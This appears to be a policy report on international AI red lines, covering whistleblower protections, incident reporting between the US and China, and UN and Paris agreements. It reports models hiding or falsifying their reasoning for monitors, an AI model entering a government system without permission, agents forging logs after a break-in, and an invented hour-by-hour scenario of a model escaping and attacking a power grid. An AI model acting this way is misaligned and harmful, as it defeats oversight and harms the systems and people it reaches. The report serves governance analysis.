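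Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies that they had followed the working norms of the time and that former colleagues were now afraid to speak (*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). They argued that if normal conduct could suddenly become grounds for dismissal, nobody at the company would know "where the line is".

Outsiders cannot easily tell which account is right. But SB 53 would probably not protect an employee who gave information to an outside evaluator, even if the concern was genuine and serious, because evaluators are not among the recipients it lists. This matters because OpenAI's own plans for independent assessment depend on employees talking frankly to evaluators, and employees will hesitate if they could lose their jobs over a misjudged disclosure.

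The company also has good reasons for some secrecy. A full description of how a model escaped could help someone attack the company or steal the model. Clear written rules on what staff may share, and with whom, would protect those secrets and reduce the risk to employees who report.

Retaliation is hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of the executive objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI cited unrelated misconduct, which the executive denies. Other employees may conclude that it is safer to say nothing, whatever the real reason for the dismissal was.

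### What insiders told Axios

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 24 November 2026, is the broadest account so far of what insiders believe. It draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer think the strongest internal models can be released safely, and that these models had been "difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests". Some of the models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the people monitoring them. If that is true, these models may be close to the Beijing red line on deception.

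Some sources thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI pointed to its new safety requirements. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". It also said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Two dozen sources are too many to dismiss as a few disgruntled employees, but most were anonymous, and the article does not identify a model, a test result or a broken rule that an authority could investigate. A confidential report to the attorney general could include these details. The sources may have chosen a journalist because they wanted public pressure, or because they did not expect an official to act. But SB 53 does not explicitly protect them for talking to the press.

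Other insiders have spoken under their own names. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition on slowing frontier AI development. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned publicly in September, saying that the people developing AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", Rozen (2026) reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*. Sources told Semafor that his resignation was the main motive for a bipartisan Senate safety bill, according to LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. So far, insiders have more visibly influenced the political debate than the fate of any particular model.

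### Reporting channels in China

China rewards insiders for reporting some dangers, but not yet for reporting the dangers of frontier AI. In 2019 the State Council told government departments to set up systems for whistleblowers and internal informants, with large rewards and strict protection for people who report serious violations or major risks. "Major risks" could easily cover a dangerous model. But the guidance is addressed to officials, and an employee could not readily rely on it in court.

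Some fields have more detailed rules. Work-safety rules from 2018 set rewards of up to 300,000 yuan (about $42,000) for reporting serious hazards or concealed accidents. Market regulators' rules from 2021 allow up to 1 million yuan for reports of major violations in areas such as food, medicines and industrial products. The work-safety scheme is the better model for red lines, because people can report a hazard before it hurts anyone. Neither set of rules mentions frontier AI, and a safety inspector who knows about mines and chemical plants could do little with a report about AI self-replication.

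The Cyberspace Administration of China also takes complaints from the public, and users can complain to the authorities about a generative AI service that breaks the rules. These channels deal mainly with online content and services already released. None appears designed for an engineer who wants to report a worrying test result from an unreleased model.

Secrecy law adds to the risk. China widened its counter-espionage law in 2023 and its state secrets law in 2024, and both use broad terms like "national security and interests". An engineer whose laboratory does some work for the state may not know whether a test result is secret. Reporting it to the right Chinese department should be fairly safe, but posting it online might not be.

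The best-known precedent is discouraging. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had privately warned colleagues about a new SARS-like illness. Li died of Covid-19 the next month, and the authorities later withdrew the reprimand and honoured him as a martyr. A Chinese engineer could reasonably conclude that being right would offer little protection when giving a warning. Staff at Chinese AI developers do not appear to have published anything like the OpenAI letters, but this does not show that they have fewer concerns.

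### Reporting to another country or an international body

An international agreement on red lines would be easier to trust if employees could report a breach to someone outside their own country, but under present law this could be a crime. American law gives people immunity if they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or an American official to report a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not mention foreign governments or international bodies, so it may not cover an American engineer who writes to the AI Office in Brussels. In China, passing state secrets or intelligence to a foreign organisation can lead to a long prison sentence, and supplying trade secrets to a foreign organisation has also been a specific crime since 2021.

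Insiders have sometimes been very important in arms control. The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining the treaty that banned such weapons. The treaty had no inspectors, and Western governments learned the programme's true scale largely from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989. Vil Mirzayanov, a Russian chemist, revealed in the early 1990s that Moscow had developed new nerve agents. Russia jailed and prosecuted him for disclosing state secrets, then dropped the case. Mordechai Vanunu, who gave a British newspaper details of Israel's nuclear programme in 1986, spent 18 years in prison.

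Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who helped found the Pugwash conferences, wanted a treaty to protect whistleblowers. He proposed "societal verification", in which citizens would have the right and the duty to report breaches to an international body. In 1997, a group of non-governmental organisations drafted a nuclear weapons convention that included protection for people who reported breaches. Governments do not appear to have put a similar clause into any major arms control treaty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, only a member state can request a surprise inspection, so an insider first has to convince a government.

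The US and Chinese governments would have strong reasons to refuse such a clause for AI. Each would fear that the other's spies could collect model secrets by posing as the international body's staff, or that a rival could delay a competitor's model with false reports. They could limit these risks by allowing employees to report only that a model had failed a named test, not how it works. But even that might reveal how advanced the company's unreleased models are.

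Each state could more easily promise that employees and contractors can report a dangerous test result to its own authorities, even when no law has been broken. California already allows this for some safety staff, and China's 2019 guidance on major risks is broad enough to support a similar rule. But a government could suppress a report about a national champion, and the employee would have nowhere else to take it.

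## Could each state enforce at home and report to the others?

A government that can suppress an employee's warning can also hide a dangerous incident from other countries. The least intrusive remedy is for each government to enforce the red lines itself and report to the others, without foreign inspectors entering laboratories or data centres. States would agree on a short list of red lines, and each would write the list into its own law and name one authority to enforce it. Each state would report to the others regularly on its enforcement measures, and immediately when a serious incident occurred.

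Each state would handle all enforcement within its own borders and give other states only information. This would involve less international oversight than the Venice statement's emergency preparedness agreements, which relied on an international body.

Governments could start quickly, because they would not need a new organisation or have to show a rival their companies' secrets. But each state would judge its own performance, much as developers do under self-certification. Some states also lack a suitable authority to name as the enforcer. The EU could name its AI Office at once, but China would have to choose between its internet regulator and several ministries, and neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has a body with clear legal power over frontier developers.

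States have used similar arrangements for other dangers for decades, with mixed results.

### Four reporting systems and their records

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, is the closest match to this arrangement. It requires every state to ban terrorists and other non-state actors from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control the materials for making them. States report their laws to a committee, which does not investigate violations.

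The nuclear accident convention was a response to Chernobyl. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the explosion for almost three days, until after a Swedish power plant had detected the fallout. Five months later, in September 1986, states adopted the convention, which obliges members to tell affected countries about such an accident "forthwith", with its time, place and likely course. Each member must also name a contact point available around the clock.

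The International Health Regulations, which countries rewrote after the SARS outbreak of 2003, bind 196 parties. A government has 48 hours to assess a worrying outbreak and then 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) if the outbreak might become an international emergency. Every year, governments also assess their own ability to detect and respond to outbreaks.

Since 1987, members of the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged yearly declarations on subjects such as high-security laboratories, biodefence research and unusual outbreaks. They have made a political commitment to do this, but it is not legally binding.

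| System | Deadline | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1540 | First report within six months | 129 states had reported after two years, and 176 by 2016 |
| Nuclear accident convention | "Forthwith" | No meaningful rate, because nobody can count hidden accidents |
| International Health Regulations | 24 hours after assessment | In late 2014, two years after the original deadline, only 64 states said they had the required capacities |
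| Biological Weapons Convention | 15 April each year | About 70 of 163 members in 2010, and a little over 100 of about 185 in 2023 |

### Why reports arrive late, empty or not at all

Many governments fail to report because they have too few officials and little to declare. In 2006, most of the states that had not reported under Resolution 1540 were in Africa, the Caribbean and the South Pacific. This problem would matter less for AI, since only a handful of countries host frontier developers. Honest reports from the United States and China would be useful even if a hundred other states sent nothing.

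A bigger worry is that reports could be false or reveal little. The Soviet Union filed declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention while it ran a secret weapons programme. The convention's small secretariat collects and circulates the declarations but has no mandate to check them. The 1540 committee can record that a country has passed a law, but this reveals little about whether anyone enforces it. Similarly, a state could truthfully report that it had banned the release of self-replicating models even if nobody in its government had ever tested a model for self-replication.

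Reports can also be late because bad news has to reach the national government before it is reported abroad. On 31 December 2019, health officials in Wuhan published a notice about a cluster of pneumonia cases. WHO learned of this from public sources and asked China for details the next day. China supplied them on 3 January, although the regulations call for a first reply within 24 hours. Local officials often expect blame for an outbreak, so they have a reason to wait until they are certain. An AI developer with a launch date has a similar reason to delay reporting a problem.

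A country can suffer for reporting honestly. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of Covid-19 in November 2021, and within days dozens of governments restricted travel from southern Africa, against WHO's advice. A country that reported the escape of an AI model could expect lawsuits, and perhaps foreign bans on its companies' products. A promise not to punish countries that report promptly would help, but it would conflict with the aim of penalising breaches.

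Vague reporting thresholds give governments an excuse not to report. The nuclear convention requires notice only if a release could be of "radiological safety significance" for another state. In autumn 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals and thought the Mayak nuclear plant was the likely source. Russia denied that there had been an accident, and no state sent a notification. The levels elsewhere in Europe were harmless, so Russia could have argued that it owed nobody a notice even if there had been an accident.

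The health regulations handle this better. Officials consider whether an event is serious, unusual or likely to spread across borders, and whether it might lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two of these four criteria are met, the government must report the event. This still takes judgement, but a government would find it hard to defend not reporting an event that clearly met two.

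Neighbouring countries can often detect radiation and disease, which discourages governments from hiding them. Outsiders cannot detect a model copying itself inside its developer's data centre, but if it breaks into foreign systems, the victims may find traces. WHO can act on unofficial reports by asking the government concerned to confirm or deny them. States could adopt the same rule for AI incidents without admitting inspectors.

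### From the May summit to the September talks

The United States and China have begun to build something like the incident-reporting half of this model. Their governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but produced no joint statement or project. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the U.S. government was lukewarm about continuing the talks after President Trump returned to office.

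Trump visited China in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry announced on 19 May that he and President Xi had agreed to hold talks about AI between their governments. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers Boeing aircraft, beef and soybeans but not AI. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails, but that they were hard to adopt "when we are competing with each other". The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more definite, saying in an interview quoted by Geopolitechs that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep the strongest models away from non-state actors.

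By September the American agenda had grown. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Washington wanted to discuss monitoring cyberattacks by AI and had raised the idea that American and Chinese labs should "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks. This would be cross-border self-certification, with companies rather than governments doing most of the reporting.

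Chinese officials saw the talks as a major goal of the coming summit. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Chen that they worried the United States might not regulate its most advanced models enough. Under the minimal model, Washington would have to address that worry in its regular reports, but it has no federal law on frontier models to report. Yet at a G20 meeting in early September, China signed the American-backed Carolina Principles, which discourage countries from writing AI-specific rules. Both governments may therefore find it easier to discuss incidents than to promise new laws.

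Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices on 20 September. The American side proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. Bessent described the aim as "moving from opaque to more transparency". *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the negotiators kept export controls on chips out of the proposal, and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted by the day after the meeting. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive".

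### What each government says they agreed

Xi's state visit to Washington ended on Friday 25 September. Kelly and colleagues wrote that day that it had produced no formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House published a list of outcomes that included an AI dialogue and an incident channel, and Beijing confirmed both on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are nearly identical:

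| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | "Established" | Agreed on its establishment |
| Purpose | "To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same, but "related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | "A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The same, but "for AI incidents" |

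The White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese text does not use the term. The difference may be harmless, but the two governments will need a shared definition if they ever have to decide whether the agreement covers a particular system.

Neither text requires anyone to send an alert. The two governments have agreed only that a channel will exist, whereas the nuclear accident convention requires states to notify one another. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes a separate Chinese account of the summit, which adds that the countries can "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" but does not explain how.

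The two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). Xinhua lists the memorandum separately from the AI channel, so an incident that looked like a military cyberattack might fall under either.

### What Shenzhen added

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said the meeting would advance the new dialogue and help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

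The official Chinese accounts are brief on the subject. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to always remain under human control. Xinhua's longer Chinese-language account adds that Trump named super intelligence, along with farm products and energy, as an area for more cooperation. The presidents also agreed to draw up an action plan for stable relations. Neither account mentions the incident channel. By early December the governments did not appear to have announced a separate session of the AI dialogue, so the November exchange may have been whatever their delegations discussed in Shenzhen.

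Bessent announced the most striking result on American television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of it. Under the first, humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that the technology makes, and under the second, no "major military operation" should begin without a human. An AI system that chose targets for a single drone on its own would break the first version but probably not the second.

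Both versions cover more than the 2024 agreement, which was limited to nuclear weapons. But that agreement called for human control over the decision, which is stronger than human involvement, because a human can be "involved" by approving a computer's recommendation in a few seconds. The White House announced the 2024 agreement, while the evidence for the new one is Bessent's account, and the Chinese accounts of the meeting do not mention military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the new agreement will work. Like the 2024 agreement, it would not bind companies.

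### What the two governments have left undefined

Bessent has said either government should be able to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not explain what counts as serious, who would staff the channel, or what either side should do after an alert.

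Recent incidents show how much the threshold matters. In June 2026 an OpenAI model in an internal exercise entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, one official might have called this a serious incident because a model had entered a government system without permission, and another might have called it minor because nobody was hurt. The break-in at Hugging Face was far more alarming, but Washington could have treated it as a domestic matter because the victim was an American company.

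It is also unsettled who would staff the line. Bessent runs the US Treasury and He Lifeng is his counterpart in the economic talks, but neither man's staff investigates escaped models. Whoever answers the line would need to reach technical experts quickly and have permission to share what they said. If the line runs through diplomats or trade officials, they may lose hours finding someone who can read the logs.

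The governments have also not said whether the receiving side must acknowledge an alert, keep it confidential or answer questions about it. Confidentiality could decide whether anyone uses the channel, because officials will hesitate to admit that an American or Chinese model has escaped if they expect the other country's newspapers to report it. In an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

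### An escaped model, hour by hour

In the earlier hypothetical, an American company's model copies itself to a real outside server on 10 December 2026. Suppose the server is in Hangzhou, in eastern China. All the events below are invented.

| Hours after escape | Washington | Beijing | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Thursday, 1 am | Thursday, 2 pm | The copy starts running in Hangzhou |
| 3 | 4 am | 5 pm | It breaks into a Chinese power company's network |
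| 5 | 6 am | 7 pm | The power company notices |
| 6 | 7 am | 8 pm | The power company reports to the Chinese authorities |
| 9 | 10 am | 11 pm | The developer discovers the escape |
| 12 | 1 pm | Friday, 2 am | The developer telephones the White House |
| 20 | 9 pm | 10 am | Washington alerts Beijing |

Beijing would hear about the attack first, because operators of critical infrastructure in China have one hour to report a relatively serious incident. But officials would know only that somebody had attacked a power company from a server paid for by an American account. The logs might mislead them, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face forged logs to cover their tracks, according to Chen. For 14 hours, a deliberate American attack would look at least as likely as an accident. Beijing could use the channel to ask, but Washington would have no answer until the developer called, and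 the published terms set no deadline for a reply.

The developer's call is voluntary, since no federal law requires it. The first fixed deadline comes from the European code, which gives the company five days to report to Brussels. A cautious company might use those days to consult its lawyers.

If Washington alerted Beijing, it would help Beijing stop the attack but also reveal where to find the weights of one of America's most advanced models. The United States restricts chip sales partly to stop China from building such models. Some officials might therefore prefer to delete the copy remotely before alerting Beijing. If the Chinese authorities noticed the attempt, they could easily mistake it for a second attack.

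If Washington decides to send the alert, it should include the server's address, a way to recognise other copies and an assurance that nobody ordered the attack. The Chinese cloud company could then shut the server down within minutes. But if every copy had started another one every four hours, 32 copies would be running after 20 hours, some of them perhaps in other countries. Beijing would also have to decide whether to destroy the weights or study them, which the agreement does not appear to cover.

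Better rules would save some of this time. If American law gave the developer one hour to tell Washington, and the agreement gave Washington three more to tell Beijing, the alert would reach Beijing after 13 hours, with eight copies running. Only better monitoring would shorten the nine hours before the developer noticed.

If a Chinese model escaped to an American server instead, Beijing would probably know sooner, because China's reporting deadlines are short. But nothing would require it to tell Washington, and China's broad secrecy laws would make officials nervous about doing so without approval from above.

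### Confidence-building measure or first piece of enforcement?

Lonergan regards the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other without limiting what they may do. Lonergan does not count them as arms control because they would not slow either country's AI development and have no means of verification or enforcement. The published wording clearly supports this view. The channel supplies at most a small part of the detection that enforcement requires, and it depends on each country to volunteer embarrassing news about itself.

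It may not even do that reliably. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary. Governments sometimes refuse to talk during a crisis to show their displeasure.

Others are more hopeful. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Chen that a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring incidents would be an important starting point. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees an effort to make stability depend less on the two presidents' personal relationship, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

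Cold War history offers some support for both views. The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow remained a way to talk in a crisis, but the nuclear risk reduction centres, which the two governments agreed in September 1987 to open, took on a larger role. Three months later, the two sides signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of missiles, and they used the centres to send the notifications it required. They later exchanged more than 25,000 messages under the New START treaty. But the treaties set the missile limits, which the centres made easier to run once the governments wanted them.

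The best argument for seeing the AI channel as a first piece of enforcement is that it could force the two governments to agree on a list of events that worry them both and warrant an alert. If that list included a model copying itself outside its developer's control, Beijing and Washington would have put one of the scientists' red lines into official language. Each government would also have a reason to make its own companies report such events, because it could only alert the other to events it knew about.

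That list does not exist yet, and even a good one would only oblige governments to talk. A country could report ten escapes in a year without forbidding its companies to build models that escape. For now, Lonergan's description is better. The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Adding a definition of a serious incident to their action plan there would be more useful than adding another statement that humans should stay in control.

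## What became of the call for a UN-backed agreement by the end of 2026?

The incident channel between Washington and Beijing places no limits on either country. Campaigners wanted a worldwide agreement on AI red lines, with enforcement, by the end of 2026. As of 5 December, governments had not reached one and did not appear to have started negotiating. They had begun to discuss AI in two new UN bodies, and a few had signed a declaration in Paris, but none of this set a red line.

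### What the campaign asked for

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* on 22 September 2025, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. It asks governments for red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". These would build on existing treaties and companies' voluntary promises, and would hold every developer of advanced AI to the same thresholds.

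More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed the call. They include all four IDAIS conveners and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once ran the body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Chinese signatories include Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, Yi Zeng of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and the Beijing Academy of AI. OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's head of information security signed as individuals. Z.ai is the only frontier developer that signed as a company.

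The campaigners endorse no particular red line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats, but they give examples that vary in strictness. One would ban developers from building a system that can copy itself without human authorisation. Another would let them build a system that helps people make weapons of mass destruction, as long as they did not deploy it. Other examples concern mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and images of child abuse. This breadth probably helped to attract signatures, but it would make negotiations harder, because a government that fears models escaping human control may also want autonomous weapons.

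In the six months after the launch, the campaigners held six workshops in five countries with officials, researchers and company staff. They report that the same six areas of risk came up each time, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Agreement on which risks to discuss is much easier to reach than agreement on what limits to set.

### How its backers would enforce a red line

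A red line has to be precise enough to test, and *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, the essay on the OECD's site, describes how experts and policymakers could make it so. They would first identify behaviour that is clearly acceptable and behaviour that clearly isn't, then study particular cases to narrow the grey area in between. In the case of self-replication, an engineer may clearly back up a model, and a model clearly may not copy itself to a stranger's server. A model that starts extra copies of itself in its developer's own cloud, to finish a job it was given, falls in the grey area. A ruling on that case would help with the next one.

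Developers would then have to prove that their systems will not cross the line, or redesign them. The essay says that developers of today's language models probably cannot prove this. Taken literally, the requirement would keep most frontier models off the market until somebody invented a safer kind. The essay accepts this consequence because it argues that the required level of safety should depend on what people need rather than on what engineers can already build. The position is consistent, but few governments would sign an agreement that outlawed their leading companies' products, so any standard they negotiated would probably be lower.

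The campaigners propose enforcement at three levels. A treaty would harmonise the rules across countries so that companies could not escape them by moving. National authorities would license advanced systems, require audits and punish violations. An international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would write auditing procedures and independently check compliance.

Experts at the Athens Roundtable, a conference held in London in December 2025, were more cautious. The Future Society, which had helped launch a campaign for a global agreement three months earlier, brought together 76 of them from 16 countries for a closed session on red lines. According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, they broadly agreed that it was more practical to build red lines into public procurement, financing and existing laws than to wait for an ambitious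 treaty.

One proposal at the roundtable was a market for independent oversight. Governments would decide how much risk is acceptable and license private organisations to certify that models meet the standard. A developer that failed could lose its licence to operate. Certifiers could bring in expertise that governments lack, but developers might look for the most lenient certifier, so governments would have to be willing to withdraw certifiers' licences too.

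Participants also wanted developers to make tamper-proof records of their claims about a model before deploying it, so that a company could not quietly change its account after an accident. Such a record can prove that the claims have not changed, but not that they were true. Many participants warned that red lines would be purely symbolic without technical means of verification.

### A political agreement or a treaty?

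The essay on the OECD's site describes the goal for 2026 as a political agreement. Leaders or ministers can make one by signing a text, which takes effect at once without a vote in any parliament. A government that breaks it may be embarrassed but has broken no law. A treaty, by contrast, legally binds the states that join it, even under later governments, unless they withdraw. In the United States, a president normally needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify one.

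Treaties usually take years, but the campaign's 15-month target had a precedent. In October 1996 Canada invited other governments to sign a ban on anti-personnel landmines by the end of 1997, and 122 countries did so 14 months later. The negotiators had an easier job in one respect, because they could define a landmine without designing a test for it. They also went ahead without the United States, China and Russia.

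The campaigners' more modest fallback was for the General Assembly to start work by the end of 2026 on a resolution welcoming red lines and inviting negotiations, or for a group of willing states to issue a ministerial statement launching treaty talks by then. Either would have started work towards an agreement but left all the difficult clauses to be written. They argued that any eventual treaty should contain a list of prohibitions, a means of verification that others can audit, and an independent body to oversee it.

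A binding AI treaty already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but sets no limit on the capabilities of frontier models.

### What each UN route could do

Every UN member has one vote in the General Assembly and none has a veto, so the Assembly could pass a resolution on red lines over American or Chinese objections. The resolution would be a recommendation, so any government could decline a request to stop the release of a self-replicating model.

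The campaigners cite the UN Declaration on Human Cloning of 2005 as a success, but it is a non-binding text adopted after talks on a treaty failed. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty to ban the cloning of human babies. Almost every government opposed such cloning, but the talks broke down because the United States and others also wanted to ban the cloning of embryos for research. The General Assembly instead adopted the declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Britain voted against it and continued to allow the research. Governments that all oppose escaped AI models could similarly fail to agree on a treaty if they disagree about whether it should cover autonomous weapons or open-weight models.

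The General Assembly can also open treaty negotiations without the great powers' consent. It did so for nuclear weapons in December 2016, and 122 states adopted a treaty banning them seven months later. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the treaty, so it does not bind them.

Only the UN Security Council can impose a rule on every country at once. It would first have to determine that there is a threat to international peace. It could then order all states to stop companies from releasing certain models, much as Resolution 1540 ordered them to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. Such an order needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. China and the United States, which have most of the frontier developers, can therefore each block any decision against their own companies.

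The Council discussed AI on 23 September 2026, at a meeting France convened. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both asked governments for safeguards, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, replied that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against technological cliques. The US and China can each veto a resolution, and given their positions, a binding one was never close.

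If governments began now, a new AI agency would open in 2030 if it took as long to set up as the IAEA, which President Eisenhower proposed in December 1953 and which came into existence in July 1957. Governments could create a simpler body by General Assembly resolution, but it could not enter a company's data centre without the host state's consent. An agency would also still face the Security Council veto. When the IAEA finds that a state has broken its commitments, it reports the case to the Council.

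In the Finnish appeal of September 2026, published by the country's president, the leaders who signed it asked UN members to explore an institution that would set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". It would be something between a forum and an inspectorate. The power to convene states is modest, but it would fill a gap in the Venice statement, which did not say who should act on an alarming test result.

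Governments might not need a new treaty for AI red lines on biological and chemical weapons. Several experts at the Athens Roundtable preferred to apply the existing conventions to AI through court rulings, because they feared new talks would produce something weaker. The Biological Weapons Convention already obliges its members, including the United States and China, to prevent anyone on their territory from developing biological weapons. Members could agree that this obligation covers AI models that give working instructions for making such weapons. No existing convention obliges governments to prevent AI self-replication.

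### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies for civilian AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses research on the technology's opportunities, risks and effects to inform policy. The Assembly appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity, in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where governments, companies and others debate policy. Neither body can make rules or order tests.

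The panel presented a preliminary report in Geneva on 6 July 2026, warning that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's abilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). Johnson's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* reports an earlier warning from the panel that AI might do catastrophic damage, either by itself or through human misuse. Yoshua Bengio, one of the panel's co-chairs, told the Geneva meeting that frontier models could deceive people and recognise when they were being tested. The Global Call's organisers had hoped the panel would also write a brief on which red lines are clear and verifiable, but it does not appear to have published one.

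The first Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July, with about 170 countries attending. UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke of red lines concerning human rights. According to *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, he said that machines may inform decisions in courts, hospitals and policing, but people must make them. For frontier systems, he asked for common baselines and common methods of evaluating and verifying risks.

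The session on safety was mostly about making different countries' rules compatible. Its facilitator called harmonisation "neither realistic nor entirely necessary", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said the Dialogue was not a "top-down platform". Costa Rica proposed that, before the next Dialogue, countries should agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories and incident reports that every government can read. These would help enforce a red line later, because regulators who classify the same escape differently cannot easily act together. But the campaigners had wanted the Dialogue to end with a document setting out the red lines themselves, and it did not. The next Dialogue is in New York in May 2027.

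### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video, at a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) contained the first list of signatories, which had six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

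Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral are among the companies that signed the Paris Call. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Germany and the European Commission are also missing from the published lists, although their leaders had both backed the Finnish appeal.

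The signatories agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive findings. Developers promised to be able to shut down models under their control, "including during training and internal use". This is one of the better clauses, because the worst incidents of 2026 happened before the models were released. Developers also promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which gives them wide discretion to refuse. The signatories recognised the value of sharing information about incidents and of exploring whether a mechanism for cooperation on them would help.

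They set no thresholds or deadlines and named no body to judge compliance. CeSIA, which had helped to launch the Global Call, fairly complained that the declaration had no means of enforcement. The Paris Call resembles the Seoul commitments of 2024, except that governments also signed it and the signatories accept that national authorities should oversee developers.

### Guterres's new deadline

Two weeks later, on 23 November, at the end of a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres asked UN members to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested countries begin by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight. He also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents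 and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

The summit's own declaration, the Bridgetown Call to Action, mainly urged governments and companies to invest in AI capacity in poorer countries. The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants had also sought support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

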